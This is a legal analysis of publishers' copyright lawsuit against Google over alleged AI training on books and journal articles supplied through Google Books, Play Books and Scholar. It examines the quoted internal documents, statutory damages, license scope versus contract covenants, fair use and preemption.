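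Google is more specific about how it will use lists of the journals each library subscribes to. Publishers can give Scholar these lists so that it can direct the library's users to articles they can read. Google promises not to use the lists for marketing or share them with third parties, and to stop using them within 30 days after a publisher withdraws them. It sets no comparable deadline for the text of the articles.

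The September 2026 version does mention AI training, in the rules for an optional program called Mediated Reading. The program provides features within Scholar for journals that a publisher selects, and the publisher can withdraw at any time. Participation "does not enable use of the participating URLs for training Gemini large language models". Google must have written this after it chose the name Gemini in 2023, so the clause cannot have governed the copying for LaMDA or PaLM. The clause establishes only that joining the program does not give Google permission to train. It does not rule out training on the same articles under some other claim of right. Still, Google evidently thought that publishers would want to know, and the plaintiffs can cite the clause as an example of how easily Google could have addressed the issue earlier.

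It may also be hard to tell an article collected for Scholar from one collected for ordinary web search. The sample instructions in the guidelines give "Googlebot", the crawler for Google's general search engine, access to the articles. If Google later trained on a file that Googlebot had fetched, the lawyers could disagree about whether the copy came from Scholar or from the web, and therefore whether it belongs under the plaintiffs' first count or their second.

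### Private terms and Google's claim to have licenses

The standard forms may not show what large publishers agreed to. In paragraph 53 of the complaint, Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs say that for decades Google's partners "have negotiated with Google" over limited uses of their works. A large publisher could have bargained over ebook prices, the length of previews, security or the return of files, and it could have added a clause reserving all other rights. The confidential 2012 settlement may contain such terms too.

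The complaint contains one hint that the contracts differed. It quotes an internal Google analysis that listed "Restrictive licenses for certain partner Books content" among the issues with using Google Play Books for AI training. If the quotation is accurate, the word "certain" suggests that other licenses were less restrictive, or that nobody had checked them. The quotation does not show whether Hachette, Cengage or Elsevier had a restrictive license.

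Variation of this kind could complicate a class action, and the issue has already come up in the California case. In *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (2025), the authors and artists suing Google divided books into subclasses by how Google had acquired them. Two subclasses cover books from particular sources, whose names are blacked out in the public version, and a third covers pirated books.

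The California plaintiffs left out works whose owners had expressly licensed them to Google for "artificial intelligence and machine learning technologies". For the rest, they wrote that "there is no license for AI use", but the testimony they cited for this is also blacked out. The exclusion shows they accept that Google has some AI licenses. Those licenses do not prove that an ordinary agreement to sell ebooks gave no such permission, because a company might buy an express license to avoid a dispute over an unclear one.

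Google, however, said in a January 2026 filing in the California case that its access to AI training materials and its use of them were legitimate, "both as fair use and licensed as applicable" (Google, 2026). The quoted words come from a report by its economist, Ryan Sullivan, who noted that the point was in dispute. Google did not say in the filing which materials it had licensed or under which agreements, so it neither admitted that it had trained on publishers' files nor claimed that the Partner Program terms allowed it to.

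Google also argued against certifying the California class because the permissions varied. Discussion at a February 2026 hearing centered on Google's existing licenses for content across its platforms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026). MLex's *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case* reports the related argument that Google had acquired the books and images legitimately.

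A book's ownership can also affect who could give permission. William Patry, Google's copyright expert in California, said questions often arise about matters such as whether a book has joint owners and whether the rights have returned to the author. Google let authors join the Partner Program themselves if they had published their own books or regained the rights. For some titles, the relevant contract may therefore be with the author, or Google may have one contract with the author and an older one with the publisher.

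### Google's general terms of service

Google's general terms for users of its services are broader. A 2017 version gives Google a license to reproduce, modify, and make derivative works from content that users upload, for the purposes of "operating, promoting, and improving our Services" and developing new ones. Developing Gemini could fit those purposes if the license applied.

The general license in Google's terms of service probably did not cover books supplied by publishers. The Partner Program and ebook sales had their own terms for publishers, and the 2017 terms of service state that some services have terms that narrow what Google may do with content. No known document says the general license covers publishers' books, and Google did not mention the license in its January 2026 filing. The May 2024 terms of service refer to AI and machine learning in a passage on improving Google's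 services, but Google had already released LaMDA, PaLM and the first Gemini models by then.

### The four supply routes compared

In paragraph 60 of the complaint, the plaintiffs quote internal documents that name Google Play Books, but none that name Scholar or the library scans. The table separates the two parts of Google Books that the complaint combines.

| Route | Supplier | Form of copy | Stated purpose | Source of the limit | What the complaint says Google did |
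| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Library Project, from 2004 | Libraries | Google's scans of print books | Search and snippet view | Copyright law, as the Second Circuit applied it in 2015 | Copied works held for Google Books for AI training, without distinguishing library scans |
| Partner Program, from 2004 | Publishers, and authors who hold the rights | Print copies for scanning, PDF or EPUB files | Search, sample pages and links to sellers | Contract: terms accepted with the account, plus any private terms | Copied works held for Google Books for AI training, without distinguishing Partner Program files |
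| Google eBookstore, from 2010; Google Play Books, from 2012 | Publishers and authors, some through distributors | EPUB or PDF files | Ebook sales and rentals | Contract: additional terms for ebook sales, plus any private terms | Copied ebooks for AI training despite internal warnings about publishers' rights |
| Google Scholar, from 2004 | Journal publishers, universities and authors | Web pages and PDFs that a crawler collects, some from behind paywalls | Search, with links to the articles | Google's guidelines and the publisher's permission to crawl; possibly a private contract | Copied articles for AI training, though nothing in Scholar authorized it |

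## 2021 to 2024: what Google's own documents are said to show

The plaintiffs support their claim about Google's services with short quotations from Google's internal material. The quotations suggest that Google trained at least one model on copyrighted books, and that people at Google discussed the risks of using books that publishers had supplied to Google Play Books. No one quoted says that Google copied Play Books files for training, and the plaintiffs are asking the court to infer that it did.

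Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs make these allegations "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe the allegations are true but lack first-hand knowledge. They give no author or title for any of the documents, and no date for the documents or the quotations. The copying they describe probably took place between LaMDA's debut in 2021 and the early versions of Gemini.

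| Paragraph | Internal material | Service named | Discussion or copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Training on public-domain books alone led to "lower performance on several benchmarks" | None | Actual training, at least as a test |
| 50 | AI teams "chose to use copyrighted books" | None | A decision, and probably actual training |
| 50 | A team was "keen to get access to high volume/high quality books asap" | None | A request |
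| 60 | Using publisher-provided books was "highly problematic for Google" and risked "$10Bs-$100Bs in potential fines" | Google Play Books | Discussion |
| 60 | Publishers might see training as infringement, withdraw their books or sue | Google Play Books | Discussion |
| 60 | A list of "issues": restrictive licenses, sensitive publishers and "Heightened risk around fair use defenses" | Google Play Books | Discussion |
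| 61 | "we don't do deals for data we already have or already possess" | None | A reason for not buying licenses |

### Better results with copyrighted books

Books are valuable training material because they are long, edited and varied. A model trained on them can learn to follow a plot or an argument over many pages, which it cannot learn from short web posts.

The benchmark result in paragraph 50, that public-domain books gave worse results, is the best evidence in the complaint that Google copied copyrighted books. To find this, Google must have compared them with something else, most likely a version of the model also trained on copyrighted books. In this kind of test, called an ablation study, developers train versions of a model on different data and measure how each performs. Many public-domain books are about a century old, which may explain the weaker results.

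But the plaintiffs quote nothing about where the copyrighted books came from. Google could have taken them from Play Books, the library scans or pirate sites, or licensed them. The plaintiffs also leave out which benchmarks Google used and how large the difference was. The name Gemini appears only in their own words around the quotations, so Google may have tested an earlier model.

The team that was keen to get access to books evidently did not have them yet. Its remark that "format is critical" may refer to publishers' ebook files, since an EPUB file contains clean text, while software sometimes misreads the words in a scan. But a team hoping to buy a collection from a publisher could have written the same thing.

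### The warnings about Google Play Books

The three warnings in paragraph 60 concern a particular service, but they do not establish that Google used that service's books.

The plaintiffs assembled the first warning from three fragments, which they joined with their own words, "in connection with its AI". A reader therefore cannot tell whether the author was worried about training a model, testing one or showing passages to users. The word "fines" is also odd, because an infringer pays damages to the copyright owner, whereas fines normally go to a government. The author may not have been a lawyer, or may have been thinking of regulators as well.

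The second warning is clearly about training language models, but it predicts how publishers would react. The risk it describes is commercial as well as legal, since publishers could pull their books from Google's store. The plaintiffs describe the subject as "secretly training" on Play Books, where "secretly" is their own word.

In the list of issues, "heightened" implies a comparison. The author may have meant that fair use would be harder to defend for publishers' ebooks than for web pages, or than for the library scans that Google successfully defended in 2015. The plaintiffs do not quote enough to show which. The phrase also suggests that the author thought Google had a fair use defense, though a riskier one than usual.

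Google's staff could have written all three warnings whether they then dropped the idea of using the ebooks or went ahead with it. The plaintiffs assert in paragraph 61 that Google went ahead, but they quote no approval, no record of a transfer and no list of training data that includes Play Books. They also do not say how any of their sample works reached Google.

Google has already made this kind of argument about other data. In October 2025, the two sides in the California case sent the court a joint letter about their dispute over FineWeb, Common Crawl and other large collections of web text, signed by Joseph Saveri for the authors and Paul Sampson for Google (*In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, 2025). Li Xiao, a Google witness, had testified that the company's data acquisition team obtained some of these collections and made them available to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory.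 Google replied that "availability is not training use". It said an internal document had proposed using several of the collections in the future, but that nobody had approved the proposal.

Google could respond to the Play Books documents in the same way. That defense would answer less of the New York case, where the plaintiffs say that making a source copy infringes copyright even if no model is ever trained on it. But a risk assessment alone does not prove that Google made a source copy either.

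The plaintiffs also allege, in paragraph 60, that copyright owners told Google it could not use works from the limited-purpose programs for AI training. They do not name or quote any of these owners. Such an objection would be strong evidence of what Google knew if it arrived before Google copied the books, but much weaker evidence if it was sent after the first AI lawsuits.

None of the quoted documents mentions Google Scholar, so Elsevier's claim over its journal articles depends on either the general allegation that Google copied from every program or the separate allegation about web scraping. A warning about ebooks that publishers uploaded for sale is poor evidence of what Google did with articles its crawler collected.

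### The engineer's remark about data Google already had

The plaintiffs attribute the remark in paragraph 61 to "Gemini's lead engineer", whom they do not name. They present it as Google's reason for copying works without permission. It is the only quotation they place directly beside the allegation that Google copied the works.

The engineer's word "data" could refer to Google's ebooks, its library scans, its index of the web or the videos on YouTube. Read broadly, the remark describes a policy of paying only for material that Google did not already hold, which would help the plaintiffs explain why Google never asked them for a license. But the engineer does not say in the quoted words that Google trained on everything it held, or on books from Play Books.

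The remark probably comes from a deposition, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification*, filed by the California plaintiffs in October 2025, cites testimony by "Gemini lead engineer Andrew Dai" in a passage about Google's use of copyrighted material. Dai's words are redacted, so the match is inferred from the job title and the subject. If the match is right, the remark is sworn testimony given after the events, and the lawyer's question would show what data Dai meant.

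Another quotation seems to have a similar origin. In paragraph 92, the plaintiffs quote an unnamed early AI developer at Google as writing that competition would force the company to develop AI faster and that "responsibility and ethical practice might be bypassed". The California motion refers to a warning by Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who worked at Google until 2023, and calls him "Google's early AI developer". The New York plaintiffs say the passage "captured the company's strategy". Its author was predicting what might happen, and the quoted part does not mention books or copyright.

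### Where the quotations came from

Google said in its August 2026 letter to the New York judge that at least some of this material came from discovery in the California case. In the letter, Google did not dispute the accuracy of the quotations, explain them or supply the missing context.

The publishers apparently learned about the documents, or became free to cite them, during 2026. In January, Cengage and Hachette asked to join the California case and filed a proposed complaint. They alleged that Google had downloaded books from pirate sources and extracted them from behind paywalls, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright lawsuits. The site asked why Google would need pirate libraries when it had its own database of books. By July, the publishers had put Google Books and Google's other services first in their account of how Google got the works.

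The fuller passages are probably among the exhibits to the California motion, but the public version of that motion is heavily redacted. According to the motion, Google turned to "three primary sources" for high-quality content, and the names of all three are redacted. A passage that appears to deal with licensing gives the date July 2023, but the event itself is redacted. The motion also alleges that Google went ahead because it was confident it could afford the cost of litigation, citing an internal document whose words are blacked out.

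The California plaintiffs say Google had no license for AI use, and they cite a witness Google chose to testify on its behalf. This testimony could carry particular weight because a company can usually distance itself more easily from one employee's opinion in an email than from the testimony of its official representative. The testimony is part of the hidden evidence, so outsiders cannot yet see whether the witness was talking about Play Books or how far the answer supports the plaintiffs.

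In October 2025, Judge Eumi Lee, who is hearing the California case, set out how the court would decide which parts of the exhibits should stay secret. Her order, *Judge Lee Order re sealing class cert exhibits* (Lee, 2025), required the parties to combine their requests in one record, with the redactions proposed by Google, the plaintiffs and outside companies marked separately, and to deliver copies to her by January 23, 2026. No unsealed version of the exhibits is known to be public.

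Press coverage does not confirm that the complaint's quotations are complete. The Association of American Publishers printed the three Play Books warnings in its announcement of the lawsuit, with the same omissions as the complaint. News reports that repeated the figure of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars generally relied on the complaint too.

In the joint letter, Google said it had given the California plaintiffs "data cards", internal records that describe datasets and link them to the models trained on them. It said it had also made 19 large datasets, totaling more than 1.5 petabytes, available for inspection. The plaintiffs replied that the cards covered only part of the training data. If Google trained a model on Play Books files, a data card or the dataset itself would prove it much more directly than an employee's warning in a risk assessment.

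### What Google told the public about its training data

Google published more about its early models than about its later ones. Its 2022 paper on LaMDA described Infiniset, a training set of 2.97 billion documents. As the plaintiffs point out, 12.5 percent of it came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The paper listed the rest as online conversations, programming sites, Wikipedia and other web pages, with no separate category for books.

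This is awkward for the plaintiffs if "early iterations of the Gemini Models" means LaMDA. Books could still have entered LaMDA through web pages, since the plaintiffs allege that C4 included text from a Z-Library site. But that would support their claim about web scraping, not their claim about books from Google's services.

PaLM fits the allegation better. In April 2022, Google reported that it had trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens of text, 13 percent of which came from English-language books. If a typical book has about 100,000 tokens, those roughly 100 billion tokens are equivalent to about a million books.

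Google did not say where it got the books. The collection was much larger than the open book datasets that AI researchers commonly used at the time, so Google plausibly drew on its own holdings. But those holdings also include many library scans of out-of-copyright books. The published percentage does not separate out-of-copyright books from copyrighted ones, or library scans from publishers' files.

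Google gave fewer details about its training data from 2023 on. The plaintiffs say its head of AI told staff early that year to stop sharing information about model development and training material with the public, following a "Code Red to focus on AI" after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In its May 2023 report on PaLM 2, Google still listed books among its training data, along with web documents, code, mathematics and conversations, but no longer gave percentages. It also listed books in its report on the first Gemini models that December, again without saying where they came from.

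After early 2023, Google kept naming broad kinds of training material but stopped publishing the size and makeup of the collections. The plaintiffs therefore overstate the change when they write that Google stopped identifying "any of its training data sources" after that point.

They argue that Google became secretive because it knew its copying was illegal. Their own account of the "Code Red" supports another explanation, that Google did not want to help its competitors. OpenAI withheld similar details about GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety. Google may have had both motives, and the change in its publications cannot show which mattered more.

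Southern (2026) reports in *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper* that Google argued in a June 2026 paper on AI governance that training on the public web should remain fair use. Google also pointed to opt-out controls and paid deals for specialized content. But an ebook that a publisher uploads for sale is not on the public web, and the publisher cannot keep it out of training with a setting on its own website. The plaintiffs could also cite the paid deals alongside the engineer's remark to argue that Google paid only when it had no copy to use.

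### What the documents could prove about willfulness

If the plaintiffs prove that Google copied their works, and Google fails to establish fair use or a license, it is liable for infringement whatever its employees intended or believed. Their beliefs mainly affect how much Google would have to pay.

In the joint letter, the authors suing in California rely on the usual test for willfulness, which is whether the infringer acted with knowledge or reckless disregard. Courts in New York apply much the same test. The California plaintiffs also quote a ruling from the lawsuit against Anthropic, in which the judge said a jury must make findings about the infringer's mental state before it can set a statutory award.

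The Play Books warnings are better evidence of Google's state of mind than of the copying. If the plaintiffs can prove the copying by other means, a jury could conclude from the warnings that Google knew some of its licenses were restrictive and expected publishers to object. The estimate of potential "fines" would make it hard for Google to argue that nobody there had noticed the legal danger.

Still, knowing that a plan carries legal risk is different from knowing it is illegal. Google had won the Google Books case in 2015, and when it built LaMDA and PaLM, no court had yet ruled on training a generative AI model, so it can argue that it reasonably expected to win again. The plaintiffs would answer that the 2015 ruling covered search and snippets, and that someone at Google had written that a fair use defense would be riskier for these books.

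The dates of the documents could decide this argument. A warning that reached managers before they approved the copying would be strong evidence of recklessness, but one that an employee wrote afterward, while assessing Google's exposure to lawsuits, would show much less about what Google knew when it acted. It would also matter whether a junior analyst or an executive wrote the warning, and whether anyone with authority read it.

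Google may also try to keep some documents out of the case by claiming attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* (2025) describes a similar dispute, in which authors and publishers suing OpenAI obtained internal messages about its deletion of a dataset of pirated books and also sought its lawyers' communications. A defendant that says it acted in good faith because its lawyers approved usually has to disclose their advice.

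Whether evidence of bad faith also weakens a fair use defense is a separate and disputed question.

### Statutory damages and the Anthropic settlement

Statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, with a maximum of $150,000 for willful infringement. If Google copied the same novel for LaMDA, PaLM and three versions of Gemini, the owner would normally receive only one award.

The total depends heavily on how many works Google copied, which the plaintiffs do not yet know:

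| Award per work | 100,000 works | 1 million works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $750, the normal minimum | $75 million | $750 million |
| $3,000, roughly the rate in the Anthropic settlement | $300 million | $3 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum without willfulness | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum with willfulness | $15 billion | $150 billion |

If a jury found that Google acted willfully, the maximum award per work would rise, but the jury could still award the minimum of $750. The largest figures are therefore legal limits, not forecasts.

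The internal estimate of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars is consistent with these rules. At $150,000 a work, Google would owe $10 billion for about 67,000 works and $100 billion for about 667,000. The plaintiffs do not say how the estimate was calculated, so this does not establish how many books Google was considering.

The only comparable payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. A federal judge in California has given it final approval and set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The settlement covers about 500,000 works, or roughly $3,000 per work before those fees and $2,800 after. *Google再遭出版商集体诉讼* (钟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives similar figures but counts 500,000 writers. The payments are per work, and an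 author and a publisher may have to share one.

That rate is four times the normal statutory minimum and 2 percent of the maximum for willful infringement. Both sides accepted it to avoid a trial. Anthropic was paying for books it had taken from pirate libraries, so Google could argue that it should pay less for copies it received from publishers. The plaintiffs could cite the internal warnings and ask for more.

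Only works that their owners registered in time would count toward these totals. If Google copied a million books and the owners of 200,000 had met the deadline, the total for those books would be between $150 million and $6 billion, or up to $30 billion if the copying was willful. The owners of the other 800,000 would generally have to sue for their actual losses and any profits Google made from the infringement, which are both hard to calculate for a single book among the many used to train a model.

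Repeated copying would not necessarily bring more books within the deadline, because courts generally treat later copying of the same kind as a continuation of the original infringement. So if Google first copied a book in 2021 and the publisher registered it late, in 2022, the publisher could not claim statutory damages merely because Google copied the book again for Gemini in 2023. To work out what Google might owe, the parties would have to establish which books it copied and when it first copied each one.

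## Whether using a work beyond the permission given infringes copyright

In paragraph 53 of their complaint, Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs accuse Google of going beyond the "scope" of the permissions under which it held their works. In paragraph 62, they conclude that Google infringed their right of reproduction. This follows only if the limited purpose for which the works were supplied restricted what Google had permission to copy. The purpose could instead have been a publisher's reason for joining a program, or the subject of a promise Google made. Breaking such a promise would be a breach of contract, which the plaintiffs have not alleged.

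The distinction matters for books in the Partner Program and Google Play Books, and perhaps for articles in Google Scholar. It matters much less for the library scans, because publishers gave Google no license for them that it could exceed.

### Why the plaintiffs sued for infringement

Under Count I, the plaintiffs ask for a permanent injunction, attorneys' fees and statutory damages. Instead of statutory damages, they could claim their actual losses plus Google's profits from the infringement. A contract claim would normally bring only compensation for the loss the breach caused, even if the breach was willful.

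An infringement claim also suits a class action because the plaintiffs can begin with who owned each copyright and whether Google copied the work, rather than with each publisher's agreement, as they would in a contract claim. Authors who never signed anything with Google can join too, if they still have an interest in the copyright. But Google can make the agreements relevant by claiming that they permitted the copying.

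Owners have less time to sue for infringement than for breach of contract in New York, three years rather than six, and any copying for LaMDA in 2021 took place more than three years before the lawsuit. In New York's federal courts, however, the three years start when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it. In *Sohm v. Scholastic Inc*, Judge Richard Sullivan (2020) reaffirmed that rule for the Second Circuit. He also limited damages to the three years before the suit, but in 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that limit for timely claims.

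The plaintiffs say Google never told them about the copying. Google could reply that its 2022 report on PaLM had already listed books among the training data.

### Limits on a license and promises in a contract

A contract can set the scope of a license and also contain covenants, which are promises to do or not do something. If Google breaks a covenant, it may owe compensation, but its permission to copy the book normally continues. A contract can also contain conditions, which Google must meet for the permission to apply.

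These invented clauses show how the wording can change the result:

| Wording | Legal effect | If Google copies the ebook for AI training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Google may copy the file to sell the ebook." | A limit on license scope | Infringement, unless Google has a defense such as fair use |
| "Google may copy the file, provided that it uses the copies only for sales." | A condition | Infringement, unless Google has a defense such as fair use |
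| "Google may copy the file for its business. Google will report each new use." | A broad license with a separate covenant | Probably no infringement, but a breach of contract if Google does not report the use |

In the leading New York case, Larry James wrote a program that retrieved files from CD-ROMs Richard Graham sold. According to the trial court, Graham agreed to pay $1,000 for each release and $1 for each disk. After they argued over who owned the copyright, Graham removed James's copyright notice and kept using the program without paying most of what he owed. The trial court awarded James $17,716 for breach of contract and $119,542 for infringement.

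In *Graham v. James* (1998), the Second Circuit upheld the contract award but threw out the infringement award. Graham's duties to pay and credit James were covenants, so breaking them did not make the copying unlicensed. internetcases' *Retrospective* explains that even a serious breach does not automatically end a license. James would have had to make clear within a reasonable time that he was canceling it, and the appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether he had.

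The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *Sohm*, where the contracts had stricter wording. Joseph Sohm, a photographer, accused the children's publisher Scholastic of printing more copies of his pictures than its licenses allowed. Scholastic did not dispute evidence that it printed 195,500 copies of a steam engine photograph it had licensed for 40,000.

The trial judge treated the print-run limits on one agency's pictures as covenants, or contractual promises, and dismissed the claims over those pictures because Sohm had not sued for breach of contract. The Second Circuit reversed. The agency's terms stated that any license was "conditioned upon" Scholastic's meeting all restrictions, and that unauthorized use was copyright infringement. But Judge Sullivan also noted that New York courts presume a term is a covenant unless the contract unmistakably makes it a condition. The publishers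 suing Google would risk having their infringement claims dismissed on the same ground if their contracts contained only promises about how Google would use the books.

Other appeals courts make the same distinction. *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 opinion by Judge Faith Hochberg, concerned free software for controlling model trains. Its license let anyone modify and distribute the program "provided that" they described their changes and met other requirements. A company allegedly used parts of the program in a commercial product without meeting those requirements. The trial judge saw at most a breach of contract, but the appeals court read "provided that" as creating conditions under California law. Both sides admitted that damages for breach of contract might be impossible to calculate, which would have left the programmer with little remedy under contract law.

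Even going beyond a license is not always infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a licensee infringes only by exceeding the license in a way that involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, according to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011). Blizzard, the maker of the online game *World of Warcraft*, had banned players from using software that played the game for them, but a player who used it neither copied nor altered the game. The EFF, a digital rights group that criticized other parts of the ruling, noted that creating a derivative work might have led to a different result.

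Google would get little help from that part of *MDY*, because copying a publisher's ebook into a training dataset directly involves the reproduction right. The question would be whether Google's license covered the copying.

The plaintiffs do not need to find an explicit condition if the license covered only certain uses. In *Universal Instruments Corp. v. Micro Sys. Eng'g, Inc.* (2019), Judge Denny Chin wrote that "copyright licenses prohibit any use not authorized". He cited a 1976 ruling on ABC's cuts to Monty Python programs, in which the Second Circuit held that a person permitted to use a work may not exceed the specific purpose of that permission.

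The best support for the plaintiffs' argument is that a use can fall outside a license even if the contract does not forbid it. If a publisher permitted Google only to index a book, show sample pages and sell it, training was outside the license. New York's presumption in favor of covenants would matter more if one clause gave Google broad rights and another restricted how it could use them.

### Who has to prove what

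A defendant that claims to have a license must prove it exists. If both sides agree there was a license but disagree about what it covered, the copyright owner must prove that the copying fell outside it. A defendant that claims fair use must prove it.

To avoid his part of this burden, Sohm argued that Scholastic should have to prove it had a license for each disputed use. The Second Circuit rejected this argument because he had said in his complaint that licenses existed. Scholastic's claim that it had kept no records of the original licensing did not change the result.

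The publishers suing Google could argue that there was never a license for AI training, so Google must prove it had one. But they acknowledge in their complaint that Google had permission for limited uses. A judge would therefore probably treat the dispute over the supplied books as one about the scope of the license, and the publishers would need evidence of what they had agreed to, in some cases many years ago.

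Google could also ask the judge to dismiss Count I for the supplied books before the publishers produce that evidence, because their complaint describes the purposes of Google's programs but quotes no license terms. In *Yamashita v. Scholastic*, another photographer's case, the Second Circuit held in 2019 that an owner who accepts that a license exists must plausibly allege that the defendant exceeded its particular terms. The publishers could answer that alleging use outside a stated purpose is specific enough, or ask to add the contract language. They have less excuse for leaving it out than for not knowing which files Google copied, since publishers should have their own contracts.

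In Scholar's case, a publisher may have given permission only by opening its website to Google's crawler. Courts call permission inferred from conduct an implied license. Lawyers disagree about whether such a license is a kind of contract, a question that *Implied Copyright Licenses* (2014) discusses. If it is not a contract, Google made no promise to break, and any limit on its use of the articles would be a limit on the license.

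### Licenses older than the technology

Many publishers joined the Partner Program or Google's ebook store before large language models existed. The two sides probably didn't discuss training such a model, so a court would have to decide whether contract terms written for one technology cover another. The Second Circuit has addressed this question mainly in cases about films and books.

*Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* concerned a 1939 contract in which Igor Stravinsky let Disney use *The Rite of Spring* in its film *Fantasia*. Disney could record the music "in any manner, medium or form" for use in a motion picture. It released the film on video in 1991, and a music publisher that had acquired Stravinsky's rights sued. Judge Pierre Leval held in 1998 that courts should read such contracts without favoring either the owner or the licensee. Under his ruling, if the words reasonably cover the new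 use, an owner who wanted to exclude it should have negotiated an exception.

Leval found that the wording was broad enough to include video. He relied partly on evidence that a small market for watching films at home already existed in 1939. Stravinsky had reserved all rights he did not specifically grant, but Leval thought this clause did not help determine what he had granted. A publisher that reserved "all other rights" in its contract with Google could face the same problem.

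Disney had also won an earlier case over songs from *Snow White* and *Pinocchio*. The owner of the songs argued that licenses for motion pictures did not cover videocassettes. A jury disagreed, and the Second Circuit let the verdict stand in 1995.

*Random House v. Rosetta Books* concerned whether the right to publish a work as a book included ebooks. Random House's contracts with authors, including Kurt Vonnegut and William Styron, gave it the right to "print, publish and sell the work in book form". Rosetta began selling their books as ebooks under new deals with the authors. In 2001 a New York trial judge, Sidney Stein, refused to order Rosetta to stop while the case continued. He thought the words "in book form" probably did not include ebooks, partly because the contracts listed other formats separately. The Second Circuit upheld his decision in 2002 without finally deciding who owned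 the ebook rights.

Training a model on a book differs more from selling the ebook than releasing a film on videocassette differs from showing it in a cinema. Disney's customers watched the same film in a new way, but a company that trains a model on a novel is not delivering the novel to a reader. A license to sell or index books would therefore be hard to interpret as covering training, even under Leval's neutral approach.

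Google would have a better argument if a contract allowed research or analysis. Software that learned from large amounts of text existed well before 2021, and the rejected Google Books settlement of 2008 listed automated translation as an example of research on the scans, so Google could say that publishers should have expected more such work. The publishers could reply that they had no reason to expect a product that would write competing books.

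If Judge Loretta Preska moves the case to California, Ninth Circuit precedent will govern the copyright questions, which could help the publishers. In *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that a 1969 license to show a film on television did not cover videocassettes. The court emphasized that home video players were not known when the parties signed the license, and that copyright law aims to protect authors.

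### Whether a license can take away fair use

Even if the publishers prove that the license did not cover training, Google can still argue that training was fair use. A person who copies a book without any license can claim fair use, and so can a company that exceeds its license, since both lack permission for the copying at issue. It would be strange if signing a contract to sell a publisher's ebooks left Google with fewer rights than someone who had only bought one.

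The Copyright Act supports this argument. Its fair use section applies "notwithstanding" the owner's exclusive rights and makes no exception for license holders. The same word introduces section 117, which lets the owner of a copy of a computer program adapt the program in certain circumstances. The Second Circuit applied that section in *Universal Instruments*.

In that case, a company that made electronics for pacemakers bought an automated testing system. Its license let it use and reproduce the system's existing source code internally, but did not mention modifying it. When the company had the code modified for new equipment, the supplier sued. Chin accepted that the license arguably prohibited the changes, but held that section 117 of the Copyright Act permitted them anyway. The ruling shows that a licensee can exceed its license and still have a defense under the Act, though it was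 not about fair use.

The Ninth Circuit considered fair use in a similar situation in *Wall Data v. Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department* (2006). The department had bought 3,663 software licenses and installed the program on 6,007 computers. The court weighed the four fair use factors and rejected the department's defense because the copying was unfair, not because the department had signed a license.

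The publishers could argue that a contract can waive fair use. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court enforced a software license that banned reverse engineering, which means taking a program apart to learn how it works. Copying a program for that purpose can be fair use, but the customer had agreed not to do it. Google could similarly have given up its right to claim fair use in return for books it could not otherwise have offered for sale.

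But someone who accepts a license to use a book for one purpose does not necessarily give up fair use for every other purpose. New York courts do not lightly presume that anyone has waived a right, so the publishers would need much clearer wording, such as a promise not to copy a file for any unlisted purpose even if copyright law allowed it. They do not allege that Google made such a promise. Without one, a court could still consider the license's limited purpose when weighing the four fair use factors, but that limit would not prevent Google from raising the defense.

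A waiver would also fit poorly with the current complaint. If training was fair use but Google had promised not to do it, the natural claim would be for breach of contract. The publishers could instead argue that the promise bars Google's fair use defense to infringement, but *Bowers* does not establish that it does, because the court there upheld damages for breach of contract.

### When copyright law overrides a contract claim

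Adding a contract claim might not have helped the plaintiffs. The Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that are equivalent to a copyright infringement claim. In the Second Circuit, a contract claim avoids preemption only if it has an extra element that makes it different in substance from an infringement claim. A promise to pay for using a work can be such an element.

The supplier in *Universal Instruments* had also sued for breach of contract over the modified code. Chin held that copyright law preempted this claim because the supplier was only trying to enforce its exclusive right to modify the work. The supplier also lost its copyright claim because section 117 permitted the changes.

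Google benefited from a strict version of the rule in *ML Genius v. Google*. Genius runs a website of song lyrics, most of which it licenses from their owners. Its terms of service banned visitors from copying the site for commercial purposes. Genius suspected its transcriptions were appearing in Google's search results, so it hid the words "red handed" in some lyrics, using straight and curly apostrophes as Morse code. The pattern appeared in Google's results. Genius could not sue for infringement because it did not own the songs, so it sued for breach of contract. The Second Circuit held in 2022 that copyright law preempted the claim, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

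A publisher that sued Google for breaking a promise not to copy its books could lose for the same reason. It might have a better chance if it sued over a promise to pay for new uses, or to delete files after the publisher left a program, because neither promise is simply a ban on copying.

In theory, a publisher could lose on both copyright and contract if a judge treated a restriction as a covenant, so that breaking it was not infringement, and then held that copyright law preempted the contract claim. Chin's reasoning makes this less likely, because he treated a complaint about use beyond a license as a copyright claim. Google would also find it awkward to argue that the publishers' complaint belongs in contract law after successfully arguing that Genius's did not.

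### One ebook under two contracts

Suppose a publisher uploaded a novel to Google Play Books in 2018, and Google copied the file into an AI training dataset in 2021. Suppose also that the publisher registered the copyright on time and that Google's records show the copying.

In the first version, the contract lets Google "store, copy and display the file to sell the ebook" and does not mention analysis. The publisher has to prove that the new copy was outside this permission. Google might argue that any online store has to analyze its books, for example to make them searchable or recommend them to customers. But those uses help sell the book, unlike collecting text for a language model, so the publisher would probably win on the scope of the license.

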